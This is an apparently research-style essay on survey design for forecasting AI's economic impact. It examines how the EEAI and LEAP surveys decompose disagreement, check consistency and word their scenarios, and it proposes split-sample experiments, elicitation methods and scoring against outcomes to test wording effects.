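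The gap looks less extreme in percentage points than in variances, which square the differences. The published shares imply that economists' views on growth within a scenario typically differed from the average by about 0.6 percentage points. Differences over the probability of rapid progress moved their forecasts by about 0.08 points. The first number is about seven times the second, whereas the variances differ by a factor of more than 50.

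The 0.08 is small partly because economists expected rapid progress to add only about 1 percentage point to growth in 2030. Their probabilities of rapid progress typically differed from the average by about 8 percentage points. That is a considerable disagreement about AI, but it changes the growth forecast by only 8% of 1 point, or 0.08. If economists had expected rapid progress to add about 7 points, the two kinds of disagreement would have been roughly equal.

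### From three percentiles to a variance

The imaginary forecasters supplied a mean and standard deviation for each scenario. Real respondents gave three percentiles for their unconditional forecast and for the rapid scenario, but only medians for the other two scenarios, so the team had to reconstruct the rest.

First they fitted a curve to each person's three numbers. For GDP growth they used a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. For household income, which can't fall below zero, they used a gamma distribution, and for percentages with both a floor and a ceiling, such as the unemployment rate, a beta distribution. They then combined slow and moderate progress into a single scenario and worked out what each person must believe about it. If m is the unconditional mean, r the mean under rapid progress and p its probability, the mean for the combined scenario is

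(m − p × r) / (1 − p)

A similar calculation gives the variance, but the result is sometimes negative, which is impossible. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 50% chance, expects growth of 6% if it happens and 4% overall, and reports a standard deviation of 1 point for the overall forecast. Growth without rapid progress must then average 2%. But an even chance of 2% or 6% already has a standard deviation of 2 points, so the person's overall forecast is too narrow to be consistent with their other answers.

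Karger and colleagues dropped such cases from the analysis. This affected 11% to 21% of economists' forecasts, depending on the question, according to their main text, but 6% to 16% according to their detailed table. In the same table, the range for the public is 22% to 42%.

These exclusions may favour the study's conclusion. An impossible variance is most likely among economists who give rapid progress a high probability and expect it to change the economy a lot, and these are the people for whom beliefs about AI matter most. The team removed too few economists for this to reverse the result, but the 0.3% might have been somewhat higher had they been kept.

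Combining the slow and moderate scenarios can also make a disagreement about AI look like one about economics. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate progress and 3.3% under rapid progress. One gives the three scenarios probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the other gives them 20%, 70% and 10%. They disagree only about AI, but because both give rapid progress 10%, the method detects no disagreement about AI. Without rapid progress, the first economist expects growth of 2.2% and the second expects 2.5%, and the method attributes this difference to economics.

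Economists disagreed much more about the probability of the slow scenario than about that of the rapid one. But growth in the slow and moderate scenarios differed by only 0.6 points at the median, so a rough calculation suggests that this problem explains just one or two of the 16 percentage points.

### How much a broad definition could hide

The division also depends on how much the rapid scenario covers. On the scale from 0 to 10 used earlier, "rapid" included everything above 7.5. Suppose two economists agree that growth would be 3% if AI reached 8 and 7% if it reached 10. When the survey asks them to assume rapid progress, one might picture AI at 8 and answer 3%, while the other pictures it at 10 and answers 7%. The analysis would count the whole difference as economic disagreement, even though they agree on the economics.

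A designer could fix this by splitting the scenario in two, with descriptions at 8 and 10. Both economists would then answer 3% for one and 7% for the other, and would disagree only about which was more likely. Splitting a scenario into narrower ones never reduces the share of the variance that is between scenarios. With a single scenario that covered every future, this share would be zero. EEAI's 5% is therefore a minimum, and it partly reflects the choice of scenarios.

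Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have pictured AI with different abilities, or AI that exceeds the threshold by different amounts. They think the effect was limited, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. This is useful evidence that respondents weren't imagining very different worlds. But two people can both assume faster progress in mental tasks and still disagree about whether AI will speed up research by a factor of two or a hundred.

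The reasons economists gave are better evidence for the team's view. Slow adoption, an ageing population and political instability would limit growth at almost any level of AI, and people who agree about AI can still disagree about these factors.

The team also compared economists who gave rapid progress more than the median probability with those who gave it less. If optimism about AI also led people to picture a more powerful "rapid" scenario, the optimists should have forecast higher growth in it. Their median forecast was slightly lower than the others' for 2030 (3.3% against 3.5%) but higher for 2050 (4.0% against 3.3%). Each group had only about 30 people, so neither difference is strong evidence.

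Sixteen of 66 economists expected growth of at least 5% in 2030 under rapid progress. Those in this group who also forecast labour force participation expected 46.6% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 under the same scenario, while the other economists expected 58.0%. The high-growth group may think that the economy responds more strongly to the same AI, or they may have pictured AI that can do many more jobs, which would both raise growth and shrink the labour force. It is unclear which explanation is right, because the survey had no question about which abilities respondents had in mind when they made their economic forecasts.

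### The dispute with Cunningham

Karger and colleagues say their result challenges Tom Cunningham's view that the disagreement is "about the AI, not about the economics". Cunningham thought people differed less over AI's current economic impact, the speed of adoption, or how easily AI services could replace human ones. Karger and colleagues note, in support of his view, that economists with very different forecasts often accept the same theory. For example, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add little to productivity, while Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek describe models in which growth explodes, but they are writing about AI with very different capabilities.

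Both sides could be right about different people. EEAI shows what divides economists who mostly expect modest effects. Cunningham was also interested in people in the AI industry, some of whom expect far more growth than anyone's median in EEAI. The EEAI team admits that its sample and scenarios may not capture the most extreme views. If someone expects AI to raise growth to 10% or more, their forecast depends heavily on the probability of getting such AI, so their dispute with a typical economist could easily be about AI.

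Nearly all of the 5.2% of variance between scenarios is individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and only 0.3% is disagreement. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a post on an economics blog, highlighted a line from a Twitter thread that wrongly attributed the 5.2% to disagreement about AI capabilities. Most of the other 95% is uncertainty too, so it would be just as wrong to call it economic disagreement.

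Before the study appeared, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) had reached a conclusion closer to that of Karger and colleagues. Coey argued that economists expect less growth largely because they take bottlenecks in production seriously. If a product needs two steps of five hours each and AI makes one of them instant, output per hour only doubles, because the other step still takes five hours.

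This argument depends on what AI can do, although it sounds economic. If AI could also do the second step, the bottleneck would disappear. An economist who mentions bottlenecks in the rapid scenario may mean that laws and building times will hold back even very capable AI, or may doubt that AI in this scenario could do all the steps, which is a view about capabilities. Scenario descriptions would have to be much more precise to separate these two views.

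### Whether the forecasts changed with the probabilities

LEAP's panel also made economic forecasts in the shortened version of EEAI. Its median economist gave rapid progress twice the probability, but Karger and colleagues found smaller differences in the conditional forecasts. The table shows median growth forecasts for the rapid scenario.

| Group | 2030, EEAI | 2030, LEAP | 2050, EEAI | 2050, LEAP |
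|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.7% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Superforecasters | 3.7% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| General public | 3.5% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

The median economist's unconditional growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% in both surveys. LEAP's economists may still have taken their own scenario probabilities into account. Using EEAI's median forecasts, moving 10 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress adds only 0.1 × (3.3 − 2.0) = 0.13 percentage points to growth, and many people round by more than that.

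The conditional forecasts could also show whether the two panels read the scenarios differently. If LEAP's respondents had less impressive "rapid" progress in mind, they should have given it a higher probability but expected it to raise growth by less. The economists' forecasts for 2030 fit this, since their medians for rapid and slow progress differed by 1.3 points in EEAI and 0.7 in LEAP. But the difference for 2050 was 1.5 points in both surveys, and the AI experts in LEAP expected rapid progress to be more likely and better for growth. A different reading of the scenario therefore can't explain the whole pattern.

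### How the team checked for contradictions

Karger and colleagues checked each person's median forecasts in seven ways. Some checks were for contradictions, such as shares of workers and unemployed people that added up to more than 100% of the labour force. Others were for answers that were merely unusual, such as growth above 30% a year, or an effect of AI in the opposite direction from what more than 85% of participants expected.

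The check closest to the law of total probability was very lenient. The team multiplied each conditional forecast by the probability of its scenario, added up the results, and compared the sum with the stated unconditional forecast. They queried an answer only if the difference was more than five times the stated forecast. Someone who forecast growth of 2.5% could have given other answers that implied 14% without triggering this check, so it could catch typing errors but little else. Some leniency was necessary because the rule holds exactly for means but not necessarily for medians.

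The team offered $50 to experts and superforecasters who spent a lot of time reviewing the answers it had questioned, and told them they could keep unusual answers that reflected their real views.

The only check that led to exclusions required an unconditional median to lie within the range of the conditional ones. This rule is fairly loose. Forecaster B, who gave rapid progress a 10% probability, could have passed with an unconditional forecast of 5.9%, because it lies between the conditional forecasts of 2.4% and 6%.

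Even so, many members of the public, who had no chance to revise their answers, failed. For growth in 2030, excluding those who failed reduced the public sample from 401 to 295 and the number of economists from 69 to 66. (The lower figures given earlier, 261 and 64, include only people whose forecasts passed for both 2030 and 2050.) More than a quarter of the public gave answers that couldn't all be true, perhaps because they misunderstood what "unconditional" meant.

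The revisions and exclusions together changed the median growth forecasts little. The unconditional medians for 2030 stayed at 2.5% for economists and 2.4% for the public. Under rapid progress, the economists' median fell from 3.5% to 3.3% and the public's from 3.8% to 3.5%. These changes are small compared with the spread of opinion, but they reduced the gap between the economists' rapid-progress and unconditional medians from 1.0 to 0.8 percentage points.

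## How to test whether wording is driving the answers

EEAI's consistency checks could catch people who contradicted themselves, but someone who consistently misreads a question will pass them all. Researchers need other methods to find out whether the wording affects the answers, and they have to plan the best ones before the survey goes out.

### Interviews before the survey

In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks someone to think aloud while answering a draft question, and then to restate the question in their own words. For LEAP's first scenario question, it would probably have been enough to ask, "What does the 30 you just entered stand for?" Anyone who replied "a 30% chance of slow progress" would have missed that the question was about the panel.

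A few interviews are enough to find a common misreading. If one person in five misreads a question, the chance that at least one of ten interviewees does so is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or 89%. For a misreading that affects one person in 20, it is only 40%.

Interviewers can also test the best-match rule by describing a hypothetical 2030, such as one with highly capable software but clumsy robots, and asking respondents which scenario fits it best. If people choose different scenarios for the same world, they must be weighing the domains differently or reading the thresholds differently. With 100 respondents instead of ten, the exercise would also give a rough idea of how divided a future panel might be.

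Careful reading is enough to catch some wording errors. EEAI's question on wealth asked about the richest 10% of individuals, but the details below it defined the figure for households. The team acknowledges in a footnote that the question should have said households.

Language models can help find such problems. For *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement* (2025), researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 list up to five features of a question that could lead people to interpret it differently. They randomly varied whether the prompt told the model to act as a survey expert, a linguist or neither. Both models are old, and the paper stresses that researchers should re-evaluate such tools as new models appear. A model's list can quickly suggest things to ask about in interviews, but it isn't evidence that real respondents misread anything.

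Interviews can't show how much a misreading changes the results. People probably also read more carefully when a researcher is watching, and few can tell whether a number or a description has influenced them. For example, a respondent whose expectations rose while reading the slow scenario will sincerely explain their answer with reasons about AI, without mentioning the scenario's wording.

### Giving people different versions at random

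A split-sample experiment randomly gives each half of the sample a different version of the question. It can measure the effect of wording even if respondents aren't aware of it. ESPAI compares wordings this way.

The number of people needed for each version is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

where s is the standard deviation of the answers and d is the difference the researchers want to be able to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. With a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a 10-point difference takes about 63 people per version. A 5-point difference takes about 251, because halving the difference quadruples the sample.

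LEAP's February 2026 wave had 231 experts, which is more than enough to detect a 10-point effect but less than half the 502 needed to detect a 5-point effect. The table gives the smallest difference each sample could detect with 80% power.

| Sample | People per version | If s = 20 | If s = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, two versions | 115 | 7.4 points | 5.5 points |
| LEAP experts, three versions | 77 | 9.0 points | 6.8 points |
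| LEAP public, three versions | 235 | 5.2 points | 3.9 points |
| EEAI economists, two versions | 34 | 13.6 points | 10.2 points |

The last column may be more accurate for LEAP. The middle half of its experts gave rapid progress a probability between 10% and 30%, which would mean a standard deviation of about 15 points if the answers followed a bell curve. EEAI's economists disagreed much more about the slow scenario, where the same calculation gives about 32 points. An experiment on those 69 people could have detected only a difference of more than 20 points.

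LEAP also has its panellists' earlier answers, which researchers can use to remove some of the variation between people that has nothing to do with the wording. If old and new answers have a correlation of r, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.7 would cut the 251 people per version to about 128, and LEAP has almost enough experts for that. However, panellists who remember their old answers may repeat them regardless of how the new version is worded.

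Asking everyone both versions would require even fewer people, but respondents would notice the similarity and try to be consistent, so only their first answer would be free of the other version's influence.

The framing tests that Murphy announced in reply to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* also cover "the elicitation environment". Murphy invited ideas for further experiments in November 2025, but the Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have published any results. It still relies on the scenarios. In the tenth wave, panellists forecast outcomes such as life expectancy under slow and rapid progress (*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*), so any problem with the scenario descriptions would affect these forecasts too.

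A split-sample experiment can show that two versions produce different answers, but not which answers are better. It also can't detect an influence that both versions share. For example, if two descriptions of rapid progress are equally vivid, comparing them can't show whether vividness raises the probabilities experts give.

### An experiment on the lowest scenario

In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching even the slow scenario by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%, and guessed that most experts would also call it unlikely if they saw it on its own. The software part of that guess now looks wrong. An experiment could check the prediction about experts. If Bouchard was right, a scenario with less progress than "slow" should have attracted a large share of their probability.

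The experiment would have three randomly chosen groups:

- One group sees the original three scenarios.
- Another sees the same three plus a "less than slow" scenario, in which AI becomes cheaper and more widely used but learns to do very little that it can't do already. This description should be about as long as the others and cover the same domains.
- The last group sees the original three plus a catch-all option, "none of these fits the world at all well".

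All three groups should get a direct probability question, so that their opinions of a future panel don't affect their answers. The best-match rule should stay as it is for the first two groups, but apply to the third only if at least one scenario is a reasonable fit.

The best number to compare is the total probability given to "slow" and anything below it. Adding a scenario below "slow" doesn't change which futures count as moderate or rapid, so this total should stay the same if people have fixed beliefs. A pull towards equal shares would raise it. In the simple formula used earlier, the equal share for "slow" and below grows from a third (one option of three) to a half (two of four), so the total rises by w/6. That is about 4 percentage points at the strength found among decision analysts (w = 0.25) and 7 at w = 0.4. The probability of the rapid scenario falls by only half as much, which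 makes it harder to use as a test.

| Result, compared with the original set | Whom it supports |
|---|---|
| The two lowest scenarios together get what "slow" got alone, and the new one gets little of it | Murphy and Tereick, because few panellists needed a lower option |
| The total is the same, but the new scenario takes half of it or more | Murphy on the best-match rule, but Bouchard on the need for a lower option, because the original set had hidden the sceptics |
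| The total rises by 4 to 7 points, and most people's answers shift slightly | Critics who worry about the list of options, but not Bouchard's claim that "slow" was far too advanced |
| The total rises much more, and many people give the new scenario a third or more | Bouchard, because the original set had made little progress look less likely |

Individual answers matter as well as averages. Even if w were 0.4, someone who gave the new scenario 30% would have to believe it was about 33% likely. Having four options would therefore be hard to accept as the only explanation for a group of answers that high.

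The catch-all group helps separate the effect of the number of options from the effect of their content. Both new versions have four options, but only one version describes stagnation. If the total for low progress rises only when people read that description, the content probably matters. This evidence would be weaker than it seems, because people tend to neglect catch-all options anyway. The catch-all option also includes futures beyond "rapid" and very uneven ones, so respondents who use it should have to write a line about what they have in mind.

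With 77 experts per group, the experiment could detect a 7-point effect only if the standard deviation is nearer 15 than 20. Even if it found no significant difference, the wording could still be shifting answers by about 5 or 6 points in either direction, so the result wouldn't show that the wording is harmless. The organisers could drop the catch-all version for experts and test all three versions on the public. They should also say in advance how large a shift they would consider important, because otherwise each side could interpret a 4-point difference in its own favour.

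An experiment today can't show what panellists would have said in 2025. AI has improved since then, so a stagnation scenario would now start from a higher level, and new scenario descriptions would have to measure progress from the day of the survey. The results would still show how adding a low-progress option changes the answers, which is the part of the dispute that matters for future surveys.

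### Asking about AI and the panel separately

titotal proposed replacing LEAP's scenario question with a short series. Question A is a direct probability question, and question B is a plurality question. Question C asks respondents to assume that progress really is rapid, by their own estimation, and to say what share of the panel will agree. It then repeats this for the other scenarios. If that is too much, titotal would drop B or C but keep A.

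This would meet the main objection on each side, because readers would get the experts' actual opinions and LEAP could still reward accuracy on the questions about the panel. It would also expose misreadings. Someone who gives rapid progress 23% in A and expects only 60% of the panel to recognise it in C has clearly thought about how the panel would vote. If nearly everyone gives identical answers to A and B, they either trust the panel completely or have ignored it.

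C is hard to score because the score depends on what the respondent will believe in 2030. Suppose someone predicted that 90% of the panel would agree if progress was rapid, and 40% of the panel then chooses "rapid". If the respondent also thinks progress was rapid, the forecast was bad, but if they think it was moderate, the forecast never applied. LEAP could ask respondents which scenario they think happened, but they would have a reason to pick whichever one makes their forecast look best. B avoids this because the vote alone decides the result.

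C also omits some of the information researchers need to connect A with B. A respondent may expect 80% of the panel to recognise slow progress, without saying whether the other 20% will choose "moderate" or "rapid". A full table of expected votes would need nine numbers instead of three. It would still give only the average vote, and a scenario's chance of winning also depends on how uncertain the respondent is about that vote. For most purposes A and B are probably enough, with half of the sample answering B first to show whether the first answer influences the second.

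Experts can be quite wrong about what their colleagues think, which is another reason to ask for their own views. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 269 AI researchers guessed the median probability that AI researchers would give that an AI system with subjective experience will exist by 2034. Their average guess was about 44%, but the actual median was 25%. A panel voting in 2030 will have seen how AI developed, so its vote may be easier to predict than opinions about machine consciousness, but we still can't assume that a forecast of what experts will say is close to what those experts believe.

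LEAP has since worded at least one question about its panel more clearly. In the eighth wave, it asked for the probability that more than 50% of panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. This is clearly a question about a probability, although it still isn't about the respondent's own view of whether AGI will exist.

### Training, discussion and revision

Some researchers use a more elaborate procedure than a questionnaire, such as SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. A facilitator trains a small group of experts to express uncertainty as probabilities, and each expert then makes a private judgement. The group discusses the differences and agrees on what an impartial observer of the discussion could reasonably believe.

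IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The experts look into the question and answer it privately, see one another's anonymous answers, discuss them, and answer again privately. Researchers average the second answers, so nobody has to agree with the group. The Delphi method also has several rounds, but participants usually communicate only through anonymous questionnaires and summaries.

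Discussion can reveal differences in interpretation that a form would hide. If one person says that the slow scenario has already happened and another calls it close to AGI, the facilitator can ask each what the dishwasher robot must be able to do. If their probabilities move closer together once they agree on a reading, the change gives a rough idea of how much the wording contributed to their disagreement. But people may also change their answers because a confident colleague sounded convincing. Even a day of discussing the same three scenarios may not remove the effect of leaving out a fourth.

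Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi in 1999 and found that it was usually more accurate than a simple average of individual judgements, but not consistently more accurate than other structured methods. In the forecasting tournaments that identified the superforecasters, less than an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by up to about 10%. These studies mostly used questions with clear answers that were soon known, so the benefit for AI scenarios in 2030 is uncertain.

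These methods take a lot of time. A SHELF workshop can easily take a day for a handful of quantities, which might be reasonable for three scenario probabilities but not for EEAI's 15 economic outcomes. IDEA and Delphi can run remotely, but then experts have to come back for another round. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda*, used a two-round Delphi to find out which research questions experts considered most important. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 took part and 12 completed the second round. Busy experts will therefore sometimes return for a second round, but the study did not measure whether that round makes forecasts more accurate, and 12 people are far too few to compare two wordings.

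A large survey could borrow the parts that are easiest to run. It could give respondents ten minutes of training, including a practice question about a future vote, with feedback for anyone who confuses a vote share with a probability. A random tenth of the respondents could then discuss their answers in small groups and revise them. If their average answers hardly changed, the organisers would have some reason to think that discussion wouldn't have changed the other respondents' averages much either.

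### Comparing related answers

After a survey is over, researchers can still compare the scenario probabilities with answers to other questions. This takes little effort, but the questions are rarely similar enough to support a firm conclusion.

LEAP's question on AGI is a good example. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost up to five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would be by 2039. Combining these medians, which is only roughly valid, gives

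0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20

or a 20% chance by 2039. Only weeks earlier, the median expert on the same panel had given 20% to *rapid progress* by the end of 2030. A world in which no human software freelancer can beat AI, and AI runs a film studio as well as a very good chief executive, sounds at least as advanced as AGI on this definition. Yet the experts gave it the same probability nine years sooner.

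This looks like a wording effect, but it could have other explanations. Rapid progress only has to be the closest of three descriptions, whereas AGI has to meet its definition in *every* non-physical occupation. AI that matched the best programmers and scientists but not the best teachers could make 2030 "rapid" without being AGI. The pull towards equal shares could also have raised the 20% for rapid progress, and we can't tell from the comparison how much each cause contributed.

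The eighth wave also asked when the rapid scenario would arrive, which should allow a closer comparison. The institute's June 2026 summary mentions this question but doesn't report the dates. The median date of 2050 for AGI can't replace them, because AGI and the rapid scenario are defined differently.

The date to compare with the earlier answers is the year by which respondents see a 20% chance of rapid progress, not the year by which they see a 50% chance. The median expert had given a 20% chance by the end of 2030, so the new date should be close to that. If it were 2037, say, news between the surveys would be the least likely of several possible causes, since the eighth wave opened only seven weeks after the February one closed. Opinions also seem to have been moving in the other direction. When LEAP repeated its question about AI's impact on society after nine months, without changing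 the scale, the experts' average rose by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and the superforecasters' by 0.39.

The change of form would be a more plausible cause. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that framing can move estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. In ESPAI, however, people asked to name a year gave earlier dates than people asked for a probability. If LEAP's panellists named a later date, this might instead be because a question about timing has no list of three options to pull answers towards one-third, or because respondents had stopped using the best-match rule and were giving the date by which they expected every detail to come true.

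LEAP could separate these causes by asking a random half of the panel the timing question and the other half the original 2030 question. If it asked both in the same wave, both halves would have seen the same news.

### Scoring forecasts against events

None of the tests so far can show which version of a question leads to better forecasts, because researchers can judge that only once the outcomes are known.

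Some forecasts of measurable AI progress have already been checked against results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasts were close on four benchmarks but about 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, LEAP's median forecast for one coding benchmark in 2026 was 14%, but a result of 33% exceeded it. These errors suggest that forecasters can underestimate AI in some areas. They don't show whether the wording was responsible, because there was no second version of the questions to compare.

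If half of the respondents had seen another version, researchers could compare the scores as well as the answers. But a single scenario question can't settle which version is better, because the result depends on one event and a good forecaster can easily be unlucky once. Suppose one version produces average probabilities of 28%, 49% and 23% for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, and another produces 35%, 45% and 20%. If the outcome in 2030 is "moderate", the squared-error scores are 0.39 and 0.47 (lower is better), so the first version looks better. If the outcome is "slow", the scores are 0.81 and 0.67, so the second looks better.

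Researchers would therefore need many scenario questions that resolve quickly, such as three possible states of household robots or AI coding tools a year from now. Suppose one version improves the score by 0.02 on average, and the difference between versions has a standard deviation of 0.10 from question to question. Detecting the improvement with the same 80% power would take

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 / 0.02)² = 196

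resolved questions. At five or six questions a month, LEAP would need about three years to ask that many, even if it asked nothing else. A version that proved better over one year might also not be the better one over five, because respondents can extend current trends for a year but have to imagine much more of the world in 2030.
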